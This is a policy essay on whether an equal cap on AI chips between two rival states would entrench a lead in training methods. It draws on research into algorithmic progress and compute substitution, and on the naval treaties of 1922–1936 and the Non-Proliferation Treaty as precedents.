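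Developers' spending suggests that they value experiments highly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If OpenAI spends its money sensibly, the other 90% must contribute a good deal. A discovery may need only a few chips once someone knows where to look, but a laboratory with many more chips still makes such discoveries more often. The lead under a cap depends on how many improvements a state makes each year, whereas Barnett's data show how much compute one improvement takes.

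### Whether a method is worth the same at every scale

The formula for effective compute treats a better method as a fixed multiplier, worth as much to a small developer as to a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Ho and colleagues had estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. The improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, gave a combined gain of less than tenfold at that scale. Adding published estimates for the improvements they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

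They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to an early kind of transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against training data, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, and both save a larger share of compute in larger runs.

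The same method can therefore look better in the hands of the state with more chips, and some of what an analyst records as a lead in methods may really be a lead in chips. An equal cap would remove that part as well, so the lead after the first day could be lower than 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of the relationship:

capability = min(algorithms, training compute) × training compute

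Here, better algorithms add no capability until a state has enough compute to exploit them. If two states train equally large models and neither has enough compute to fully exploit its algorithms, they would reach the same capability even if one had better algorithms.

The team extrapolated a long way, from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to runs of about 10²² FLOP. When they changed the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for more than half of the gains, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning took up much of the compute. Ho and colleagues had instead found, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), that methods which become more valuable with scale had contributed very little. However, they fitted equations to published models,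 and because compute and methods improved together over those years, it is hard to separate their effects in such data. The controlled experiments are small, but they are better evidence on this point.

Gundlach and colleagues also argue that limits on compute may slow discovery itself, because an improvement that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. The transformer does not fit this argument well. By Barnett's count, it was among the discoveries on the list that took the least compute, and its advantage was already clear in 2017. The transformer shows that a method can take little compute to find but many chips to exploit. The worry may be justified for other methods, but two states with equal chips would then face the same difficulty.

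One objection to this whole argument is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a long-lasting limit, developers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has tested this on the scale of a national cap. If this is right, past data overstate how much a cap would narrow the lead in methods, and the state that adapted first would gain an advantage that past trends don't predict.

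### Whether researchers can replace chips

The objection also holds that the state with more skilled researchers would make better use of an equal number of chips. That depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above 1, a laboratory can make up for missing chips fairly well with more people. When it is near 0, people and chips are needed in fixed proportion, like drivers and cars, so extra people are idle.

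Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and companies that shifted more towards compute in response could presumably replace one with the other more easily. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

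The answer depends on what counts as an input. When the authors used raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace compute easily. When they used the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its best ones, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour could not replace experiments at all.

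If two states have equal chips but one has twice as many researchers, the effect of a cap depends on the elasticity. When compute and labour have equal weight in the equation, an elasticity of 2.58 gives the better-staffed state 47% more research effort, so the two states progress separately at different speeds. With an elasticity of 0, the extra researchers add nothing if the other state already has enough to keep its chips busy, because experiments limit progress.

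The data don't show which estimate is correct. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. It is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute, although the two sources may define research and training differently. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is correct, and a paper they wrote with Cunningham and others calls the findings inconclusive.

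Two states with the same number of chips may not have the same amount of compute for research. If the leading state's companies serve hundreds of millions of customers, it may have fewer chips left for experiments than a rival with a smaller market, so an equal cap could favour the lagging state in research.

### When AI systems do the research

When AI systems do research, chips can supply research labour. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, as a developer's algorithms improve, it can run more AI researchers on the same chips. If both states set aside the same number of chips for AI researchers, a state with a 1.8-fold lead in methods would have 1.8 times as many of them as the other. Its lead would then help to produce the next improvement, and the cap would not prevent this.

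Whether such a lead grows depends on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much faster discovery becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If the answer is more than 1%, progress speeds up even when compute and staff stay the same, which is roughly the situation under a fixed cap. If two states have equal chips and staff, the one ahead would then extend its lead. If the answer is less than 1%, the lead would shrink.

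For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation puts the increase at about 9%, based on a fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves and that is very likely too high. In a separate test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements early but made little more progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human researchers ran into diminishing returns far more slowly.

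But the feedback seems to be strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A five-year agreement could begin below the threshold and end above it. The lagging state would then have good reason to fear even a small lead in methods, because that lead would compound. Without a cap, though, the leading state would also have more chips for its AI researchers and would probably pull away even faster.

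### How far methods spread

Whether developers progress separately or copy each other depends on how long each can keep an advantage to itself. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer.

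Compute explained 80 to 90% of performance among the best models. Progress that all developers shared was worth a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or between three- and fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues found about the same rate for methods as a whole, so a lagging state with access only to shared knowledge could progress at a respectable pace. DeepSeek's latest methods also came largely from elsewhere. The company had developed five of the 17 improvements that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, and he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

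Some developers also have secret advantages. Mertens and colleagues found that some got up to 61 times as much from their compute as others, mostly with smaller models. Their study compares companies, so it is weak evidence about countries. They count distillation as part of a developer's technique, and they estimate one average advantage for each developer over the whole period, so their results can't show whether that advantage lasted three months or the full two and a half years. Efficiency also differed 41-fold between the more and less efficient models from the same company.

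Some methods would be hard to copy even without secrecy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on whether small developers can catch up with the frontier, mentions proprietary data and techniques tailored to one company's models and hardware. These could slow the followers substantially, though the followers would still catch up in the long run if some progress remained shared. That would mean a longer delay and a larger lead, but the lead would not grow without limit.

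The recent past is best described as the state behind in methods copying the leader some months later, with a smaller amount of separate progress. Experiments probably affect the pace of discovery, but the evidence that they control it is weak. Under these conditions, an equal cap would leave the leading state with a modest and fairly stable lead in methods, if it had one to begin with. The greatest threat to that result is that the leading state might respond to the agreement with secrecy, which can force the other state to develop methods separately instead of copying them.

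### When the objection holds

In the table, the objection holds if the cap entrenches the lead. It holds in part if the lead grows under the cap but would have been larger without it. It fails if the lead stays at its reduced level, shrinks or passes to the other state. In every row except the first, the lagging state would have remained behind in chips without the cap. The figures are based on an assumed chip ratio of 3.1, a lead in methods of 1.8 and a five-year agreement.

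| Condition | The objection | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The lagging state would have overtaken its rival in chips, and its methods are worse | holds | It adds more compute each year than its rival, by enough to close the gap in stocks before the agreement ends |
| Secrecy stretches the delay in copying beyond 19 months | holds | Its laboratories take more than a year and a half to reproduce new methods |
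| The leading state moves money from chips to researchers and gains more than 50% a year in methods, instead of 20% | holds | Hiring and research spending jump after signing, and its models pull away quickly at equal training compute |
| Methods advance separately, at rates the cap does not change | holds in part | Models trained with equal compute differ more each year |
| AI systems do most of the research, and the feedback passes the threshold | holds in part | Progress speeds up in both states without more chips or staff |
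| The lagging state copies at a constant delay | fails | New methods reach its models after a steady number of months |
| Experiments limit discovery | fails | The leading state's methods improve more slowly after it gives up chips |
| The leading state was ahead only because of its chips | fails, and the lead may change hands | At equal training compute, the lagging state's models are as good or better |

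## What the naval ratios of 1922 to 1936 show about equal and unequal limits

The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 are the nearest precedent for a cap on chips. They limited the total tonnage of each state's largest warships but not the quality of its weapons and crews, which, unlike tonnage, rivals could only guess at. Japan accepted a lower limit than Britain and the United States in 1922, but in 1934 it demanded an equal one, and the two stronger powers refused.

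### How existing strength became a ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning new capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies then treated as the measure of their power. The American government invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a conference in Washington in November 1921, and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened it with a complete plan. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) contains his speech and the plan. Under the plan, the three main navies would abandon the capital ships they were building, scrap many older ones and start no new ones for ten years. They would measure strength in tons of displacement, roughly the weight of a ship.

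Hughes wanted each state's share to be based on its existing strength, including work done on unfinished ships. He argued that all states were equally free to compete and could find reasons to build more. The United States offered to scrap 15 new ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. The Spectator (1921) put the total to be scrapped by all three navies at 66 ships.

The plan left Britain with 22 capital ships of 604,450 tons, the United States with 18 of 500,650 tons and Japan with 10 of 299,700 tons, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. Japan's tonnage was therefore 59.9% of America's. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, reproduces the treaty signed in February 1922, which rounded this balance to a ratio of 5:5:3. As the navies replaced their old ships, Britain and the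 United States could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Britain and the United States could also each have 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers and Japan 81,000, which was again 60% of the American limit.

This cap was equal for Britain and the United States. Britain had more ships and more tonnage when the conference opened, but its fleet was ageing. The report in Papers Past cites a calculation that by 1924 the United States would have 18 capital ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, while Britain would have one, the Hood. Britain thus gave up a lead it expected to lose. A state can also prefer a cap when it has the means to overtake its rival. The United States was about to overtake Britain but accepted a limit that held it back, largely because Congress and the public did not want to pay for the fleet their government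 had planned.

### Why Japan accepted 60%

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength since its defence plan of 1907, as The Japan Society notes in a review of a book by the historian Sadao Asada. The difference between 70% and the 60% Hughes offered mattered a great deal for the war Japan's officers expected. They planned to fight the American fleet in two parts, first the ships in the Pacific and then those arriving from the Atlantic. If the American fleet counts as 10 and each part as 5, Japan would enter the first battle at 7 to 5 under the 70% ratio and at 6 to 5 under the 60% ratio.

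Lanchester's square law, a standard model of battles fought with guns, shows the difference this makes. It assumes that a fleet's fighting power rises with the square of its size, so that if the larger fleet fights to the end,

surviving strength = √(larger fleet² − smaller fleet²)

At a 70% ratio, Japan would have √(49 − 25) ≈ 4.9 left to meet the second American force of 5, nearly an even fight. At 60%, it would have only √(36 − 25) ≈ 3.3. The model leaves out repairs, aircraft and luck, but it shows why naval officers treated 70% as a threshold.

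A few days after Hughes's speech, another newspaper in Papers Past reported from Tokyo that Japan would ask for 70 to 80%. The Japanese delegation was divided. Katō Kanji, its chief naval adviser, argued that because America could build so many more ships in a war, Japan needed a larger share in peacetime. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and leading delegate, thought the same industrial gap made a building race hopeless. Japan's economy was less than a fifth the size of America's, and arms already took nearly half of the government's budget.

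The ships under construction were evidence for the minister's view. If both navies had kept the fleets in Hughes's plan and also finished the new ships he wanted to scrap, the United States would have had about 1.12 million tons and Japan about 589,000, or 53% of the American total, so a 60% limit was better for Japan. However, Japan had planned eight more ships, and Congress might have refused to pay for all the American ones. As with chips, whether the limit held the weaker state back depended on what each side would have built without it.

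By December, according to a third report in Papers Past, the talks had narrowed to the battleship Mutsu, the ten-year building holiday and fortifications in the Pacific. Mutsu was Japan's newest battleship, and schoolchildren had donated money for it, but Hughes had put it on his list for scrapping. Japan kept it and gave up an older ship, the Settsu. In return, the United States and Britain were allowed four new battleships between them. The United States completed two more and scrapped two old ones, which raised its retained tonnage from 500,650 to 525,850. Britain could build two if it scrapped four.

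The concession on fortifications had a more lasting value for Japan. Under Article XIX, the three powers agreed not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on most of their Pacific islands. The restriction covered the American Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii, and British Hong Kong but not Singapore, which lay just west of the treaty's line. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes the American and British pledge as the return Japan received for its lower limit. Without a strong base in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have to fight thousands of miles from its docks, so the pledge made Japan's 60% limit less of a disadvantage near Japan.

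American negotiators also had secret help from the Cipher Bureau, a small codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, which was reading messages between Tokyo and its delegation. According to Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, these revealed that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were seeking. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a short history by the NSA, is more cautious, calling the intelligence "of mixed importance" because some translations arrived after the press had printed the same news. But it agrees that the decrypts helped push Japan to its minimum. The decrypts explain why Japan got no more than 60%, but not why it was willing to go that low.

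Yardley made the operation public in a 1931 book that sold well abroad. Japanese officers who already resented the ratio could now say that the Americans had cheated to get it.

### What tonnage left out

Hughes assumed that capital ship tonnage could represent the strength of a whole navy. His advisers told him it was a fair measure of relative strength, provided that smaller warships stayed in reasonable proportion. He therefore proposed the 5:5:3 ratio for smaller warships too. Britain and the United States would each have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, while Japan would have 270,000 and 54,000. Britain wanted more cruisers to protect its empire, and France refused a low limit on submarines. The treaty set no national totals for any of these ships. It limited only individual cruisers, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

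Navies then competed in the types of ship whose numbers the treaty had not limited. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, a naval history, describes a contest in "treaty cruisers" built to the full 10,000 tons, and in fast, long-range submarines. France and Japan in particular used them to make up for their smaller battle fleets. The size limit became a target because few admirals wanted to send a smaller cruiser against an enemy's 10,000-ton one. A ceiling on training runs could also become a target, with every developer training models right up to it.

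Hughes deliberately left naval aircraft out of his plan because states could easily adapt commercial planes for naval use, which would make a limit impractical. The treaty restricted aircraft carriers but not the planes on them or the skill of the pilots. By the end of 1941, carrier planes could sink the battleships that the treaty had limited.

Japan also made better use of each ton. Its crews trained hard for battles at night, when a smaller fleet could get close before the enemy's guns had much effect. In the 1930s the navy adopted a torpedo that burned pure oxygen instead of compressed air, which gave it a far longer range and left little visible wake. Neither advance added to Japan's tonnage. Rival navies could not tell the torpedo's range by studying a cruiser in harbour, and American officers learned it only during the war. These advances are the closest naval counterpart to a lead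 in methods. They helped Japan win several night battles in 1942 but could not make up for the number of ships that American yards were by then producing.

The treaties required governments to tell one another the size and guns of each new ship but provided for no inspections, so even the counted tonnage depended on trust. Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit. A chip agreement with inspectors would be stricter in this respect, and so might push even more of the rivalry into methods.

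### The London limits of 1930

Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits but failed to agree, mainly because the British and Americans disagreed over cruisers. The three powers reached an agreement in London in 1930. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a reproduction of the treaty text, gives these limits in tons for the end of 1936. The last column is calculated from them.

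| Class of ship | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

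The two sets of cruiser figures reflected a bargain over quality. The United States wanted large cruisers for the Pacific, and Britain wanted many smaller ones to guard its trade. The treaty let the United States replace each of its last three heavy cruisers, of about 10,000 tons, with 15,166 tons of light ones. Replacing all three would bring its cruiser total to 338,998 tons, two tons short of Britain's 339,000. Negotiators had in effect agreed that a ton of heavy cruiser was worth about one and a half tons of light cruiser. They could set this rate because both sides could see the guns. Two states could not do the same for training methods unless each let the other examine its methods.

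Japan's total was only about 1,300 tons short of 70%. The treaty also slowed American building. The United States would have 15 heavy cruisers by 1935 and could complete the other three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938. In 1935 Japan's allowance would equal about 72% of the heavy cruisers America had built. The ratio would fall to 60% only if the United States finished all 18, and the treaty called for a new conference before then. For as long as the treaty lasted, Japan's diplomats had won most of what the navy wanted.

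The equal limit on submarines was less generous to Japan than it looked, because it hurt the weaker naval power most in the one class where it was strong. Japan had wanted to keep about 78,000 tons, roughly its existing fleet, because it planned to use submarines to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. The equal limit of 52,700 tons was about a third lower.

Time magazine reported that Wakatsuki Reijirō, Japan's chief delegate, had gone to London to win 70% of total tonnage. He came within a fraction of a percentage point of that goal, but the London treaty still split the navy. The fleet faction, officers who wanted a larger fleet, fought the treaty faction, who accepted the limits. The fleet faction accused the government of overriding the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, on a question that belonged to the emperor's military command. In November 1930 a nationalist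 shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through. Hamaguchi later died of the wound.

### When Japan demanded equality

By 1934 the fleet faction controlled the navy's policy. Japan proposed what it called a common upper limit, the same maximum tonnage for each of the three powers, set as low as possible. It also proposed abolishing battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it considered offensive weapons. In December it gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington Treaty.

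Japan had a serious case for equal limits. Hughes had based the ratio on the fleets of 1921, and Japan saw no reason to be bound permanently by the sizes the fleets happened to have that year. Japan also argued that a lower, equal limit would leave no navy strong enough to attack another across an ocean. As early as 1921, Katō Kanji had said that Japan deserved parity on principle and that a 70% ratio was already a concession.

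Britain and the United States replied that equal fleets would not give equal security, because their own fleets had to defend more than one ocean. Suppose Britain had to keep a third of its battle fleet in Europe. Under the old ratio of 100 to Japan's 60, it could send 67 to the Far East and have a slight advantage there. With equal totals, it could still send only 67, and Japan would have 100. The United States could match Japan under the old ratio by keeping 60% of its fleet in the Pacific, but with equal totals it would have to keep all of it there. Japan would also be fighting near its own bases, and the pledge on fortifications, if it survived, would weaken Japan's opponents further.

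The London conference opened in December 1935. Japan walked out in January, and in March the United States and Britain signed a treaty with France that limited the size of individual ships but not national totals. The earlier Washington and London limits expired at the end of 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were sure they would win any race, and The Washington Post saw "no cause for excitement". The leaders were right about shipbuilding, since Congress voted in 1940 to enlarge the navy by about 70%. But the historian Stephen Pelz, whom the Institute cites, concluded that the failed conference began the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor. Because Japan could not win that race, it had a reason to strike before it fell too far behind.

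### Why the system failed

Historians emphasize different causes of the failure. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace it to a struggle inside the navy. The Navy Ministry defended the limits while officers on the Naval General Staff worked against them, and the conflict peaked over the London Treaty. According to the Japan Society's review, Asada also thought that Japan and the United States had reached a real détente by 1922, but that the refusal of a 70% ratio alienated much of the navy. Katō Tomosaburō had been able to control the dissenters, but nobody else could after he died in 1923.

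Other accounts emphasize events outside the navy. The Washington conference had also produced treaties on China and the Pacific, which left the powers with less to fight over. The Depression weakened the governments that supported those treaties, and in 1931 Japan's army seized Manchuria. Once Japan intended to expand in China despite American and British opposition, it had less use for a fleet designed for peace. On this view, a more generous ratio for Japan would have preserved the limits for a few more years at most.

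Naval officers in several countries had a different complaint from the start. They thought the size of a navy should depend on the threats it faced, while the treaties set it according to budgets and politics. The limits did not adjust as threats changed after 1922. The London Treaty did let a member exceed its limit, after giving its reasons, if a state outside the agreement built enough ships to endanger that member. The other members could then expand in proportion. The clause did not help when the new threat came from another member.

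The simplest explanation, that 60% was too low, doesn't fit the figures well. Japan received a ratio of almost 70% in smaller warships in 1930, and the opposition became more violent. By then its officers saw 70% as a promise their government had twice failed to keep, and they objected to civilians deciding the matter at all. Asada's account explains this opposition better than the ratio alone does, but it doesn't explain why the officers won the argument after 1931. The events in Manchuria matter more for that.

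### What carries over to chips

The naval limits of 1922 were unequal because they followed existing strength. An equal chip cap would instead give both states the same limit, even though one had better methods. The naval case therefore provides little evidence about whether rivals of unequal strength will accept equal limits. Britain and the United States had equal limits, but they were already close in strength and had little reason to fight each other. France and Italy also had equal limits, although the treaty let France keep about a fifth more tonnage at first. France accepted parity only under American and British pressure, and no stronger powers could press the United States and China in the same way.

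Hughes's rule, a freeze on existing strength, would be much harsher if applied to chips. At a national compute ratio of 9 to 1, it would allow China about 11% of the American total, and Japan's navy found 60% humiliating. An equal cap would give the lagging state far more than any naval treaty offered Japan. It would also require a sacrifice from the leading state that Hughes never considered, since he gave up 15 unfinished ships but kept America's lead over Japan.

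The dispute of 1934 is a better guide to the objection. Equal tonnage would have favoured Japan because the limits did not account for the oceans its rivals had to defend. Equal chip caps would favour whichever state has the better methods. In both cases, the state without the advantage the limits leave out has reason to refuse equal numbers, whether or not it is the stronger power overall. Either the United States or China could be behind in methods, so either could object to an equal chip cap. The state ahead in methods could also object, as Britain did, that it needs part of its allowance for other commitments, such as serving customers.

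Rivalry will probably move to whatever a chip agreement leaves out, as it moved to cruisers after 1922. The naval powers were able to count cruisers too, though it took them eight years. Negotiators could likewise add other hardware to a chip agreement, but they could not add methods, which have no unit like the ton. This problem is less severe because AI laboratories usually reproduce one another's discoveries within months, whereas Japan kept the performance of its torpedo secret for years.

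The pledge on fortifications suggests that a state can be compensated with something other than more of what the treaty limits. The pledge addressed Japan's fear of a hostile fleet based nearby without changing the ratio, whereas the extra battleship changed it and led directly to demands for more ships. An offer of extra chips later in the negotiation would invite the same response from the leading state.

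The naval timetable would not suit chips. A cruiser laid down after 1919 counted as over-age only after 20 years, so a ten-year holiday lasted half a ship's working life. If training methods improve threefold a year, ten years would multiply their efficiency by about 59,000. If two states copied the naval powers and waited most of a decade to hold their first review conference, a ratio that both considered fair at signing could be badly out of date before the conference met.

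## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the states that went without

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is far more unequal than the naval ratios were. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and requires every other member to do without them. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 members. The experience of the members without nuclear weapons shows what states have accepted in return for staying behind, and how much of it they received.

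Article IX of the treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so. A state that built a bomb later can join only by giving it up, as South Africa did in 1991.

### The exchange on paper

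In Resolution 2028 of November 1965, the United Nations General Assembly asked for a treaty without loopholes, with workable means of enforcement and an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It also wanted the treaty to be a step towards disarmament. In the same resolution, the Assembly welcomed a joint memorandum on the subject from eight states outside the two military blocs, including India, Brazil and Sweden.

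Safeguards are the inspections and material accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty's main articles divide the obligations as follows.

| Article | States with nuclear weapons | States without them |
|---|---|---|
| I | may not give weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to get them | no duty |
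| II | no duty | may not receive, make or seek help in making weapons |
| III | may export nuclear material only under safeguards | the same export rule, and safeguards on all their own peaceful nuclear activities |
| IV | keep the right to nuclear energy and help others to develop it | keep the same right and may share in equipment, materials and knowledge |
| VI | negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | the same |

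Article I placed very little burden on the five nuclear-weapon states, since they had few reasons to give nuclear weapons away. The obligations of non-nuclear states in Articles II and III were heavier and much more exact. A non-nuclear state that joined at the start had to begin talks on safeguards within 180 days and bring an agreement into force within 18 months of beginning them. Article VI has no such timetable. It calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date" and gives no date for disarmament.

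States without weapons won some control over how long the treaty would last. The two superpowers had wanted it to be permanent, but other governments refused to bind themselves forever in return for a promise to negotiate. They compromised on a term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members could also hold a review every five years, and any member could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. But any of the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty could block an amendment.

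### How much of it arrived

The earliest benefit to a state that gave up the bomb was that most of its neighbours made the same commitment, which inspectors checked. This benefit did not depend on the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty giving anything up. NTI, an American nuclear security group, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with averting a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. There are nine today. Nobody can say how many there would have been without the treaty, because cost and alliances also discouraged governments from building bombs.

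The states that went without nuclear weapons received some of the peaceful technology the treaty promised. About 30 countries now run nuclear power stations, and many more have had help with medicine and agriculture. But in 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier governments responded by forming a group to restrict exports, especially of the equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, which can serve either a power or a weapons programme. Developing countries have complained ever since that Article IV promised them more. Article V also offered members cheap access to nuclear explosions for peaceful jobs such as digging canals, but governments soon stopped wanting them.

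The record on disarmament depends on the dates chosen. Malaysia's delegate, in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), gave figures that add up to about 39,100 warheads for the five nuclear-weapon states in 1970 and 41,200 in 1995. In between, the total had climbed to around 70,000. By January 2025, all nine nuclear-armed states together had 12,241, about 70% below the 1995 figure, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) count in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The cuts came mainly from the end of the Cold War and from treaties between Washington and Moscow. States without nuclear weapons took no part in negotiating those treaties.

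The last of those treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. *A Broken Bargain*, an article from the British security think tank BASIC, notes that Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year and that the United States had not reciprocated. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons, and several, including China, are adding to them.

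Security assurances came last and in the weakest form. The treaty itself contains none. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, each of the five nuclear-weapon states made its own declaration about not using nuclear weapons against members without them. The Security Council took note of these declarations in Resolution 984 on 11 April 1995, six days before the conference that would decide the treaty's future. A government can revise such a declaration more easily than a treaty. Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine assurances about its borders in 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT and agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

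### How the 25-year term ended

States without nuclear weapons had kept the right to decide, at the 1995 conference, how long to extend the treaty. If they thought the five nuclear-weapon states had done too little, they could insist on a short extension and ask them to do more before the next one.

South Africa's lawyers had identified a way to do this without endangering the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, they described extending it for a series of fixed periods, with a vote between periods. Several delegations liked the idea, and many wrongly took it for South Africa's own position. According to the Association's *The NPT in 1995*, South Africa and Indonesia proposed a milder plan at the conference, which would make the treaty permanent but also strengthen the reviews and set principles for judging the five nuclear-weapon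 states.

A majority of states initially opposed indefinite extension, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Networked Nonproliferation*, a review of the political scientist Michal Onderco's book on the conference. The United States lobbied hard, with a delegation of 58 people under Vice President Al Gore, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had left reluctant governments without another superpower to turn to. By the end, about 110 of the treaty's 179 members had sponsored Canada's proposal for indefinite extension, more than the 90 needed for a majority, while Indonesia's rival proposal had 14 sponsors. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, saw no need for a vote, and the decision passed without one on 11 May.

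Malaysia's delegate told the conference that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have had a different result. He said indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states "a carte blanche". He had wanted the treaty extended in rolling 25-year periods, which could have continued forever but would have let members regularly judge whether those states were keeping their commitments.

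This leverage was probably weaker than he supposed. States without weapons needed the treaty to restrain one another, so letting it lapse would have hurt them as much as it hurt the five nuclear powers. Malaysia itself promised in the same speech to remain a member. The number of warheads also rose slightly over the 25 years in which the leverage existed. It did have some effect as the deadline approached, since the security assurances came just before the conference and the five accepted a 1996 target for a treaty banning nuclear tests.

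The five recognised nuclear-weapon states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and it would leave them with the know-how from their earlier tests. In 1995, Arab states also secured a resolution in favour of a Middle East without nuclear weapons, partly because Israel had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No such zone exists, and disagreement over it kept the 2015 review conference from adopting a final document.

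### The review of 2026

Since 1995 the treaty's review conferences have been the main way for states without nuclear weapons to hold the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to account. The conferences work by consensus, so any member can block a text that criticises it. Of the 11 held so far, only five have ended in substantial agreement.

The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document. Elbahtimy points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three conferences in a row had never failed before. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts but did not put the last to a decision. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) says the president knew he lacked the votes.

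The immediate obstacle to consensus was Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February. Early drafts discussed at length Iran's failure to comply with its safeguards. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that by the fourth draft one disputed paragraph remained, which included a line that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to American insistence on mentioning Iran's programme.

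By then the drafts had also lost much of their language on disarmament. They no longer included the call for a successor to New START, the criticism of states enlarging their arsenals, or the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. Malaysia had wanted certainty on that last point in 1995.

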